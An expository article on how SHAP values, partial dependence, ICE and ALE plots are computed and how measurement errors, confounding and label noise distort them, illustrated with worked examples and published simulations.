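# SHAP values and partial dependence plots for models trained on noisy data

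## How SHAP values and partial dependence plots are computed

SHAP values and partial dependence plots are common ways to describe how a machine-learning model turns its inputs into predictions. A SHAP value is one input's share of one prediction, and a partial dependence plot is a curve of the average prediction against one input. Scientists who have fitted a model to measurements use both to decide which quantities matter for an outcome and how. For example, they may want to know whether rainfall matters more than soil acidity for a crop's yield, and whether the yield levels off above some amount of rain. Measurements contain errors, and a model fitted to them can carry those errors into its predictions and so into the explanation. How far this happens depends partly on the arithmetic of the two methods, which can be done by hand for a small model.

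### The fitted model and the regression function

Training data form a table. Each row is one case, such as a farm field or a patient, and holds the recorded values of several inputs and of a target, the quantity to predict. A learning algorithm picks a function, called the fitted model f̂, that predicts the target from the inputs with little error on those rows. A popular algorithm for tables is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

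Most regression algorithms minimize squared error. For cases with identical inputs, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of their targets. With unlimited data and a flexible enough algorithm, the fitted model f̂ would therefore approach the regression function, f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average of the target Y for given input values x. If the target is a class coded 0 or 1, f(x) is the probability of class 1. Real samples are finite, and a different sample would have produced a different f̂, so Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) treat f̂ as random in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. The model's error is the difference f̂ − f.

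### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members according to what each one adds. A few researchers had already applied the rule to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017) did so in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and named the result SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". The model's inputs take the place of the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction.

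Imagine that nobody has yet looked at the case's inputs, so that the best guess at the prediction is the average. Now reveal the inputs one at a time. Each one moves the guess, and after the last one the guess equals the prediction. An input's contribution is the size of the move when its turn comes. That size usually depends on which inputs came earlier, so the SHAP value is the average move over all possible orders:

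$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d inputs, S is a subset that leaves out input j, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of the d! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. In every order, the changes in the expected prediction as inputs are added sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the SHAP values do too.

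Shapley's rule leaves v open, and for a fitted model this is a real gap, because f̂ needs a number for every input, including the unknown ones. *Marginal* SHAP borrows the missing numbers from a set of n reference cases, often a sample of the training data, whatever the known inputs happen to be:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\bigl(x_S,\;x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

In marginal SHAP, the known inputs keep their values from the case under study, x_S, while the others take their values from reference case i. *Conditional* SHAP averages only over values that occur together with the known ones, so v(S) = E[f̂(X) | X_S = x_S]. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then assumed independent inputs to simplify the calculation, which turns it into the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value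 functions agree only when the inputs are independent.

An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how marginal and conditional SHAP differ. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f̂ = x₁. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½. Marginal SHAP assigns the whole difference of ½ to x₁. Conditional SHAP assigns ¼ to each input, even though the model does not use x₂, because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁.

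### A worked example

Take a fitted model for the growth of a plant, in centimetres, from water x₁ and fertiliser x₂, each in some convenient unit:

f̂(x₁, x₂) = 3 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂

The product term is an interaction, so fertiliser has an effect only when there is water, and the effect grows with the amount of water. The reference data are four plants with (water, fertiliser) equal to (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The model predicts 3, 3, 7 and 11 for them, an average of 6. The prediction to explain is the 11 for the last plant.

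| Known inputs | Predictions to average | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 3, 7, 11 | 6 |
| water = 2 | 7, 11, 7, 11 | 9 |
| fertiliser = 2 | 3, 3, 11, 11 | 7 |
| both | 11 | 11 |

If water comes first, it moves the guess from 6 to 9, a contribution of 3. If it comes after fertiliser, it moves the guess from 7 to 11, a contribution of 4. Water's SHAP value is the average of the two, 3.5. Fertiliser contributes 1 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1.5. The two SHAP values add up to 5, the difference between the guess with both features (11) and the guess with neither (6).

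To see where the halves come from, write the same model around the averages of the two inputs, which are both 1:

f̂ = 6 + 3(x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

For this plant, the terms after the 6 are 3, 1 and 1. The last term is the joint effect of the two inputs, which the Shapley formula splits equally between them. The SHAP value of 3.5 for water is therefore the effect of water alone (3) plus half of the effect that needs both inputs (0.5), and a reader can't tell from the value alone that it combines the two.

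### Partial dependence, ICE and ALE

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting, also introduced partial dependence (PD). To find the PD of a model on input j at the value x, set that input to x in every reference case, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the predictions:

$$\widehat{PD}_j(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\bigl(x,\;x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

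Repeating this over a grid of values gives the curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) note in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that the curve approximates the PD of the true relationship, because it uses f̂ in place of f and averages over the sample instead of the whole population.

For the plants, the PD curve of water is 3 + 2x₁ + x₁ × (average fertiliser), which simplifies to 3 + 3x₁. At x₁ = 2 its height is 9, which matches the table because, when one input is known, the value function of marginal SHAP is the PD curve at that input's value. When several inputs are known, it is the joint PD of those inputs. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives the general form of this value function. Marginal SHAP values and PD curves are based on the same averages, so an error in f̂ that shifts the averages shifts both.

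A PD curve can hide differences between cases because it is an average. Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting the prediction for each case separately as the input varies, which gives one individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve per case. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. Among the plants, the ICE lines for water have slope 2 for the two without fertiliser and slope 4 for the two with fertiliser. The PD line has slope 3, which matches none of the four plants. Goldstein and colleagues also simulated a more extreme example, in which the target rose with an input X₂ at slope 5 when a third input was positive and fell at slope 5 when that third input was negative. They fitted a boosted-tree model to 1,000 such cases. The PD curve for X₂ was nearly flat, as though X₂ hardly mattered, while the ICE curves split cleanly into a rising group and a falling one.

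PD also pairs each value of an input with every combination of the others, including combinations that never occur. Accumulated local effects (ALE), from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoid most of this. Cut the range of input j into K short intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K. For each case in interval k, change input j from the lower edge to the upper edge, leave everything else alone, and note the change in the prediction. Average those changes within the interval, then add up the averages from the left:

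$$\widehat{ALE}_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\bigl[\hat f(z_k,x^{(i)}_{-j})-\hat f(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{-j})\bigr]-\text{constant}$$

Here k(x) is the interval that contains x and n_k is the number of cases in interval k. The constant makes the curve average zero over the data. ALE needs two predictions per case, while PD needs one per case for every point on the grid, so on a grid of 50 points PD needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE.

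ALE and PD curves can differ even when f̂ is exactly right. Apley's example is f̂ = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation r. The PD curve of x₁ is zero everywhere, because x₂ averages zero. ALE instead accumulates the local effect of x₁, which is x₂. Among cases with x₁ = z, x₂ averages r·z, so the ALE curve is a parabola, ½r(x₁² − 1). (Apley's preprint omits the ½.) Apley considers it largely academic which curve is more meaningful, since neither should be used alone when the interaction is this strong.

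### Linear models

Suppose the model has no interactions and no curvature: f̂ = a + b₁x₁ + … + b_dx_d. Revealing input j replaces its average x̄_j by its actual value x_j and leaves the rest of the sum alone. The guess therefore moves by the same amount in every order, and the marginal SHAP value is

φ_j = b_j(x_j − x̄_j).

In a linear model, the PD and ALE curves of input j are both straight lines with slope b_j, the input's coefficient. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the SHAP formula with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, whose inputs average zero. The SHAP values of the case (1, 1, 1) are then 1, 2 and 3. A change in a fitted coefficient changes that input's SHAP values and the slope of its PD line in the same proportion, so the effect of noise is easiest to work out in a linear model.

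### What the software computes

The Shapley formula sums over every subset of the inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million subsets, so practical programs need shortcuts.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It evaluates v(S) for a selection of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with one 0-or-1 variable per input marking whether that input was known. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression covers all subsets. The weights are largest for subsets that contain very few or nearly all of the inputs.

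TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees and sums of trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a way to track all the subsets of inputs down a tree together instead of one by one. They reported explaining a model of 1,000 trees, each ten splits deep, in 0.08 seconds. In their version, a case follows its own branch at a split on a known input and both branches at a split on an unknown one, weighted by how many training cases went each way. The current SHAP software still does this if the user supplies no reference data. Otherwise it computes marginal SHAP by default, and the documentation suggests supplying 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen cases.

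For boosted-tree classifiers built with the XGBoost library, SHAP values by default explain the log-odds of the class, not its probability. A SHAP value of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and how much this changes the probability depends on the starting probability.

Conditional SHAP is harder to compute than either because the analyst must first estimate, for every subset of known inputs, how the unknown inputs vary given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is an attempt to use large pretrained models for this estimation.

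Scientific papers mostly report a ranking of inputs rather than the SHAP values of single cases. The ranking is usually based on the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of an input's SHAP values over many cases, ignoring their signs. Over the four plants, water's SHAP values are −2.5, −3.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so its mean absolute value is 3. Fertiliser's is 1, so water ranks first. Lundberg and colleagues prefer this measure to older ones such as gain, the total reduction in error from a tree's splits on an input. They give an example in which making a model depend more on one input lowers that input's gain.

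In a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value of input j is |b_j|, the absolute value of its coefficient, times the input's average distance from its mean. An input can therefore rank high because its coefficient is large or its recorded values are widely spread, and measurement noise affects both.

### The explanation of an error

One property of these methods does most of the work in tracing noise. Keep the reference data fixed and write the fitted model as the regression function plus an error, f̂ = f + (f̂ − f). Every v(S) in marginal SHAP is an average of predictions, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The Shapley formula then only subtracts and weights these averages. It follows that

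φ_j(f̂) = φ_j(f) + φ_j(f̂ − f),

and likewise PD(f̂) = PD(f) + PD(f̂ − f). The same holds for ALE with fixed intervals, and for conditional SHAP if the conditional distribution stays the same. The explanation of the fitted model is the explanation of the regression function plus the explanation of the model's error.

Suppose the true regression function for the plants is f = 3 + 3x₁ + x₁x₂. The fitted model's coefficient for water is then too small by 1, so its error is −x₁. For the plant with two units of each input, the SHAP values of f are 4.5 for water and 1.5 for fertiliser, and those of the error are −1 and 0. Adding them gives the fitted model's SHAP values found earlier, 3.5 and 1.5. The slopes of the PD lines for water also add, with 4 for f and −1 for the error giving 3 for the fitted model.

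Heiß and colleagues prove that the bias of a model's partial dependence (PD) curve at x, meaning its average error over many fitted models, equals the bias of the model itself averaged over the other inputs. If the model predicts too high for some cases and too low for others, the errors can cancel and leave the PD curve correct. Errors in the same direction across the data don't cancel, so their full average appears in the PD curve.

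The property holds only on the scale being explained, so for a classifier explained in log-odds, f has to be the log-odds of the true probability. It does not hold for TreeSHAP without reference data, because the weights come from the branches of the particular tree, and another tree with identical predictions but different splits can have different SHAP values. It also does not hold for rankings by mean absolute SHAP value, because taking absolute values is not a linear operation. Random error in f̂ that cancels in an average of SHAP values can therefore still raise an input's ranking. For example, if an input is irrelevant in f but the model's error gives it SHAP values of +0.2 in half the cases and −0.2 in the rest, the values average zero but the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.2.

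### Three places where data can be wrong

The training targets, the training inputs, and the data used to compute the explanation can all contain errors. The linear formula b(x − x̄) shows how the effects of these errors differ. Errors in the targets can affect the result only through the coefficient b, because the targets are not used after training. Errors in the training inputs also act through b, but they do so because the algorithm relates the targets to incorrect input values.

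The x and x̄ come from the data used for the explanation, x from the case under study and x̄ from the reference cases. If x is recorded too high by u for that case alone, its SHAP value is off by b·u even when the model is perfect. If the instrument reads too high by u for every case, x and x̄ shift together and the SHAP value does not change. The slope of a linear model's PD line is b whatever the reference data contain, but when the model has an interaction, the slope can depend on those data. For the four plants, the PD slope of water is 2 plus the average fertiliser, so if the reference data record fertiliser half a unit too high, the slope rises from 3 to 3.5 with no change in the model.

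A laboratory with a small set of careful measurements could use them as reference data to explain a model trained on noisier ones. More often, analysts use the same data to train the model and to explain it, so an error in an input affects the explanation twice, through the fitted model f̂ and through the averages used to explain it.

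## What an explanation can be true to

An analyst who calls a SHAP value correct may mean any of three things, which can be distinguished using an example from *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019). In it, students who study longer get better grades, and a teacher uses last year's data to fit a model that predicts study hours from grades. For one student with a high grade, the grade has a SHAP value of +3 hours.

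This value is *true to the model* if the model's prediction for that student is 3 hours above its average prediction. It is *true to the data* if students with that grade did study 3 hours more than average. It is *true to the mechanism* if raising the grade would raise the hours by that much. This value is not true to the mechanism, because giving students extra points does not change how long they studied. A SHAP value can therefore describe the model and the data exactly and still be useless for predicting what would happen if someone changed the input.

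The standard an explanation should meet depends on who uses it. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a model audit, which checks the model against known facts or rules, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the world. An auditor may care how a lending model treats an applicant who could not exist, but a scientist has no use for that information.

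An explanation can be true to the model without being true to the data. SHAP does not guarantee that inputs with large attributions are informative about the target. *Feature salience* (2026) calls this guarantee the statistical association property and reports that many developers and users believe SHAP has it. A suppressor, which is unrelated to the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input, also gets nonzero SHAP values.

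### Four premises between the explanation and the physics

A scientist who reads a SHAP value or a PD curve as a fact about a physical process relies on four premises:

1. The method computes its stated quantity for the fitted model.
2. The fitted model f̂ is close to the regression function of the recorded data.
3. That function equals the regression function of the true quantities, which error-free instruments would have recorded.
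4. The regression function of the true quantities reflects a causal effect.

An explanation needs only premise 1 to be true to the model, premises 1 and 2 to be true to the recorded data, and all four premises to be true to the mechanism.

Suppose each unit of water adds 2 cm to a plant's growth and plants get 1 unit on average. For a plant with 2 units, the SHAP value of water should be 2 cm. In each row of the table, one premise is false and the others are true.

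| False premise | What goes wrong | SHAP value of water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference cases are a few dry plants, which average 0.6 units of water instead of 1 | 2.8 cm |
| 2 | The training sample is small, and by chance the fitted slope is 2.6 | 2.6 cm |
| 3 | The meter's random errors vary as much as the true amounts of water, which halves the slope in the recorded data | 1 cm |
| 4 | Plants with more water also got more sunlight, which nobody recorded and which adds 1 cm per unit of water | 3 cm |

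The halving is exact if the amounts and the errors are normally distributed. A large test set would reveal the wrong slope in the second row, because the model would predict worse than it could. It would not reveal the noisy meter or the missing sunlight, because in those rows the model already predicts as well as the recorded data allow, and the test set has the same flaw as the training set.

Errors can also cancel. If sunlight added 2 cm per unit of water instead of 1, the slope for the true amounts would be 4, the meter would halve it to 2, and the SHAP value would be correct even though two premises were false. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a scientist who reaches a true belief by such luck does not have knowledge. A model's accuracy depends only on how well its predictions match outcomes,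 and an explanation's faithfulness depends only on how well it matches the model. Neither is checked against the mechanism, so in their view improving either cannot establish what the mechanism is.

Oh and Jin discuss a case from DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), who trained networks to detect a viral lung infection in chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks used the markers that label the left or right side of the image. These markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Oh and Jin then consider a proxy that always predicts the disease, such as a way of positioning patients that accompanies it in every hospital anyone can test. A model that uses the positioning would make the same predictions in all these hospitals as one that uses the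 disease, so no test score could distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one could, but someone would have to arrange it.

Oh and Jin still accept explanations as hypotheses, as long as theory, experiments or other outside evidence supports them. That seems right for premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 are about computation, statistics and measurement, and a laboratory can check them without knowing the mechanism.

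### The dispute over model and data

Marginal and conditional SHAP fill in unknown inputs differently, and researchers disagree about which is right. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP. They distinguish a property of an object, such as a person's weight, from the number someone enters into the program. The two normally agree, but entering a different weight changes the output without changing the person's height, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution, as they do in marginal SHAP. The argument does not require knowing what causes what outside the computer. Marginal SHAP also gives a value of zero to an input the model does not use, while conditional SHAP can give credit to an unused copy of another input.

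Their experiments add less than their argument. They fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data and measured how far each kind of SHAP value was from the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. But that product is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, so the experiment shows how far apart the two methods are but can't show which one is right.

Conditional SHAP is meant for scientists who want to learn about the data rather than about a particular model. If two inputs are strongly correlated, many models predict equally well, and which of the two a given model uses is partly an accident. Chen and colleagues tested this with measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A Lasso tends to keep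 one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, even if a dropped gene is the one that affects the response. Conditional SHAP gives the dropped gene some of the credit for the prediction, whereas marginal SHAP gives it none. When they ranked genes by mean absolute SHAP value, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list.

Marginal SHAP did better in their other experiment, on loans. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. That ranking is therefore more useful to an applicant who wants a better score, although a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of repaying the loan.

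Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and their evidence supports that. The goal can even be to credit inputs the model doesn't use. In a mortality model that left out body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave the index some importance because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. In the same way, conditional SHAP could reveal that a lending model depends on a protected characteristic through other inputs.

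The gene result also depends on using the Lasso. Chen and colleagues replaced it with an Elastic Net, a linear regression that tends to spread coefficients over correlated inputs. Marginal SHAP on this model did about as well as conditional SHAP on the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist who wants credit spread over correlated inputs can therefore get it by choosing a model that spreads its coefficients.

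For noisy data, the dispute over whether to use interventional or conditional SHAP matters less than it may seem, because both start from the same fitted model, f̂. If a noisy meter has halved a slope in f̂, conditional SHAP does not correct it.

### A ground truth for partial dependence

An estimate can be wrong only if there is something it is an estimate of. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data*, supply this for PD by applying the same formula to the regression function f instead of the fitted model:

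$$PD^{\text{true}}_j(x)=E\bigl[f(x,\,X_{-j})\bigr]$$

They illustrate the need for this definition with a researcher who studies heart disease by fitting a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to data on 918 people. The PD curve shows that the predicted risk rises with age and has a small bump at about 55. Under the definition, the bump is real if the PD curve of f has one too. The researcher can't check this, since f is unknown outside simulations. But the definition lets researchers study the estimate's errors, which come from the bias and variance of the learning algorithm (premise 2) and from averaging over a limited number of reference cases (premise 1).

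The ground truth does not always exist. A regression function has no value for combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 4 kg. Ordinary PD may average over such combinations, for which the fitted model still returns a number but there is no true number to compare it with. Molnar and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which averages only over combinations that occur. It shows the expected outcome among cases with a given value of the input, so it includes the influence of everything that tends to accompany that value.

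The definition also uses the data as recorded. With the noisy water meter, the regression function of the recorded data and its ground-truth PD both have a slope of 1. An estimate that matches this PD perfectly still gives half the physical effect.

Freiesleben and colleagues place this in a general account of learning from fitted models. The individual weights of a neural network do not stand for things such as a mass or a distance, as the symbols in a physics formula usually do, so only the network's whole input-output function can represent the phenomenon. What that function represents depends on how the network was trained. For example, training with absolute error fits the model to the median outcome instead of the average, so two models of the same data can have different explanations without either being wrong.

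Their procedure has five steps, which they demonstrate on records from Portuguese schools:

1. State the question as a formula. Here it is how the expected mathematics grade varies with the grade in Portuguese, E[Y | X_p].
2. Check that a perfect model could answer it. A perfect network would give E[Y | X], the expected grade given all the recorded attributes. Averaging this over the other attributes, as they are distributed among students with a given Portuguese grade, gives E[Y | X_p].
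3. Apply the same averaging to the fitted model, which gives the conditional PD curve. A small error in the model then causes only a small error in the answer.
4. Estimate the curve from the available students.
5. Calculate how uncertain it is.

The curve rose mainly between grades of 8 and 17 out of 20. Few students had grades outside that range, and the confidence intervals there were wide, mostly because of uncertainty about the model. The intervals also depend on the assumption that the learning algorithm is right on average over many training sets, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

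In the fourth step, they added copies of the student records with the Portuguese grades shifted by up to 3 points, reasoning that grades are noisy anyway. This adds examples of rare grades but does not remove the noise already in the recorded grades, so premise 3 is still unresolved.

Their account covers only associations. A school could use it to estimate the mathematics grade of a student who is good at Portuguese, but not, in general, to learn whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades.

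### When a PD curve shows a cause

PD curves can sometimes answer causal questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes E[Y | do(X_j = x)] for the average outcome if someone set input j to x in every case. Zhao and Hastie noticed that Pearl's formula for calculating this from observational data is the formula for PD:

$$E[Y\mid do(X_j=x)]=\int E[Y\mid X_j=x,\,X_{-j}=x_{-j}]\;dP(x_{-j})$$

The equation holds if the other inputs meet Pearl's back-door criterion. First, input j must not affect any of them, directly or through other variables. Second, together they must block every back-door path, which is a chain of arrows between input j and the outcome that starts with an arrow into input j. The simplest such path runs through a common cause, or confounder, like the sunlight that went with the water. Recording the sunlight and including it in the model blocks that path.

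Including more inputs does not always help, because an input caused by two other variables can open a path that was closed. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables …”*, adds that the data must contain the relevant combinations of inputs. He points out that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically if the outcome is the model's own prediction. This is why Janzing and colleagues could make causal claims without knowing anything about the world outside the program.

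Zhao and Hastie applied the causal reading to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that pollution did not cause any of the other recorded attributes, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these attributes blocked all back-door paths. In the PD curves from three kinds of model, predicted prices hardly changed until pollution was fairly high, then dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from an unrecorded confounder. They recommend PD curves as a source of causal hypotheses, not as a replacement for experiments.

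The rule against including variables that the input affects is easy to break, since analysts usually give a model every variable they have. In another of their examples, Japanese cars travel much further on a gallon of fuel than American cars, but the American cars in the data also have engines more than twice as large. In a random forest that includes engine size, the difference in fuel economy between the countries is much smaller, because the comparison is between cars with engines of the same size. This excludes the part of the difference that comes from American carmakers building larger engines.

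An input's direct effect is the effect of changing it while the other inputs keep their values. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) states as a proposition that PD curves show direct effects on a model's output, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) finds that marginal SHAP values likewise omit indirect effects. A scientist who wants the total effect has to leave the intermediate variables out of the model.

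### The customer-retention example

The documentation of the SHAP software contains a warning against causal readings, with a simulation in which the true effects are known. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, generated 10,000 customers who either renew a subscription or don't. The log-odds of renewal are

7 × (0.18 × product need + 0.10 × economy + 0.05 × discount + 0 × ad spend + …),

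where the dots stand for the remaining terms, which include monthly usage, the time since the last upgrade, random noise and a constant. They trained a boosted-tree model on eight inputs but withheld two variables, how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into. By SHAP value, the three most important inputs were the discount, ad spend and the number of bugs reported.

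Discounts help renewal slightly in the simulation, yet their SHAP values fall as the discount rises, because the simulated sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less. Under the published code, a customer with a need score of −1 gets an average discount of about 31%, and one with a score of +1 gets about 19%. Compared with the second customer, the first customer's lower need reduces the log-odds of renewal by 2.52, and the larger discount raises them by only 0.04. The model is given the discount but not the need, so it correctly learns that a large discount predicts a lost customer. Premise 4 fails here, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

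Bug reports have a similar problem. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal a little less likely, but customers who need the product report more of their bugs and are also more likely to renew. The SHAP values therefore rise with the number of reports, which would mislead a company that used them to decide how to increase renewals.

Ad spend has no effect on renewal, but its SHAP values are positive. Dillon and colleagues call this observed confounding, because ad spend depends on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, which both affect renewal and are inputs to the model. This would not be a problem for a model that learned f exactly, because f does not change with ad spend, which carries no further information about renewal once the other two inputs are known. Premise 2 fails here because the algorithm favours simple models, and ad spend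 is a convenient summary of two useful inputs. Those inputs also almost determine ad spend, so the data contain little evidence of what happens when it changes alone.

To correct for this, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning. One model predicts ad spend from the other inputs, and another predicts renewal from the same inputs. A final regression then tests whether the two models' prediction errors are related. The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method wrongly estimated a large negative effect, because it can't adjust for a need that nobody recorded.

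The SHAP values for sales calls have the right sign but are too small. Calls lead to further interactions with the customer, and the model attributes most of the effect to those interactions. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This worked because the simulation assigns calls at random, so they have no confounders. The state of the economy is also independent of the other variables, and its SHAP values matched its true effect even in the full model.

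One simulation can't show how common such errors are. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) generated 500 random causal systems in each of eight settings and compared several importance measures with the true effects of changing each input. SHAP's correlation with the true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, so it carried some causal information. But the plain correlation between each input and the target did at least as well in every setting.

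Flaxman and colleagues also took data from a real experiment with marketing e-mails and added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing that column could not have made anyone visit the shop's website, but SHAP ranked it first. Their own method, designed to estimate causal effects, also gave it a large effect.

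## Errors in the target values

If a model has learned the regression function of the recorded data exactly, errors in the targets can distort its explanation only by changing that function. Some small errors add a false effect to the function, even though some larger errors leave it unchanged.

### Errors in a measured quantity

Let the recorded target be Y + ε, where ε is the error. An ideal model trained with squared error learns the average of this sum:

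$$E[Y+\varepsilon\mid X=x]=f(x)+E[\varepsilon\mid X=x]$$

If the errors average zero at every x, the last term is zero, and the SHAP values and PD curves are exactly those of f, however large the errors are. Zero-mean noise that is independent of the inputs meets this condition. So does noise from an instrument that is less precise on hot days, as long as its readings on those days are right on average. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, also explains that target errors add scatter but no bias because positive and negative errors average out. Ting studies models that predict high values too low and low values too high, and warns that people sometimes blame noisy targets for this pattern when errors in the inputs cause it. With a finite sample, target noise still makes the fitted model vary more from one sample to the next.

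If the errors have a nonzero average b(x), the ideal model learns f + b, and its SHAP values are those of f plus those of b. Suppose a plant's growth depends only on water, f = 2x₁, but the growth sensor reads 0.5 cm too high for every degree of greenhouse temperature, x₂. The model learns 2x₁ + 0.5x₂. For a plant kept 4 degrees above the average temperature, temperature gets a SHAP value of 2 cm, as much as an extra unit of water, although it has no effect on growth. More training or test data from the same sensor would not reveal the mistake.

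Other systematic errors do less damage. A sensor that always reads 3 cm too high raises the whole PD curve by 3 cm but doesn't change the SHAP values, because the average prediction rises by the same amount. A sensor that reads 10% too high makes every SHAP value 10% larger but doesn't change their order. A sensor that cannot read above 10 cm is more misleading, because it flattens the top of the PD curve and makes it look as if extra water stops helping.

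### Transformed targets and absolute error

Analysts often take the logarithm of a skewed target before training. Some use the Box-Cox transform, (yᵏ − 1)/k, which approaches the logarithm as k approaches zero. Errors that average zero before a curved transform generally do not average zero after it. For example, if the true value is 1, readings of 0.7 and 1.3 have errors that average zero, but the errors in their natural logarithms average −0.047.

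For a smooth transform g and fairly small noise with standard deviation σ, and assuming that the inputs fix the true target exactly,

$$E[g(f+\varepsilon)]\approx g(f)+\tfrac12\,g''(f)\,\sigma^2$$

For the logarithm, the second term is −σ²/(2f²), which is largest where f is small. With σ = 0.3, it lowers the average logarithm by 0.045 at f = 1 but by only 0.011 at f = 2. The true rise between the two points is 0.693, and the model learns a rise of about 0.727, which is 5% too steep. (The exact figure depends on the shape of the noise. If every reading is either 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, it is 0.729.)

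The second term also contains σ, so an input that affects only the instrument's precision can receive a nonzero SHAP value. If f is 1 at every temperature but the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 at low temperatures to 0.3 at high ones, the model's prediction on the log scale falls by about 0.045. Taking the logarithm avoids this problem when the errors multiply the true value by a random factor that is independent of the inputs. The factor then becomes an added error with the same average for all inputs, which doesn't change the SHAP values.

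Different errors affect a model trained with absolute error, because it learns the median. Suppose a fault adds 10 cm to one growth reading in ten, but only in hot greenhouses. The mean reading in those greenhouses rises by 1 cm, and a model trained with squared error attributes that rise to temperature. The median does not change if plants with the same inputs have the same true growth.

Skewed noise can make absolute error less accurate than squared error. Suppose that in hot greenhouses the error is −1 cm in 80% of readings and +4 cm in the rest. These errors average zero, so training with squared error gives the right answer. But their median is −1 cm, so training with absolute error makes temperature falsely appear harmful. Absolute error therefore protects well against rare gross errors, but poorly against noise whose skew varies with an input.

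### Random flips of a class label

When the target is a class coded 0 or 1, errors cannot average zero everywhere. A true 1 can only be wrong by −1 and a true 0 only by +1, so the average error depends on how common each class is at x. If p is the true probability of class 1 and each label is wrong with probability q, a recorded 1 is either a true 1 with a correct label or a true 0 with a wrong one:

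$$p_{\text{rec}}=(1-q)\,p+q\,(1-p)=q+(1-2q)\,p$$

With a flip rate q of 0.2, a PD curve that should rise from 0.1 to 0.9 rises from 0.26 to 0.74. The constant q cancels from the SHAP values, which all shrink to 0.6 times their original size. Their order and the ranking of inputs by mean absolute SHAP value stay the same. With a flip rate of 0.5, every SHAP value is zero, and above 0.5 every SHAP value has the wrong sign.

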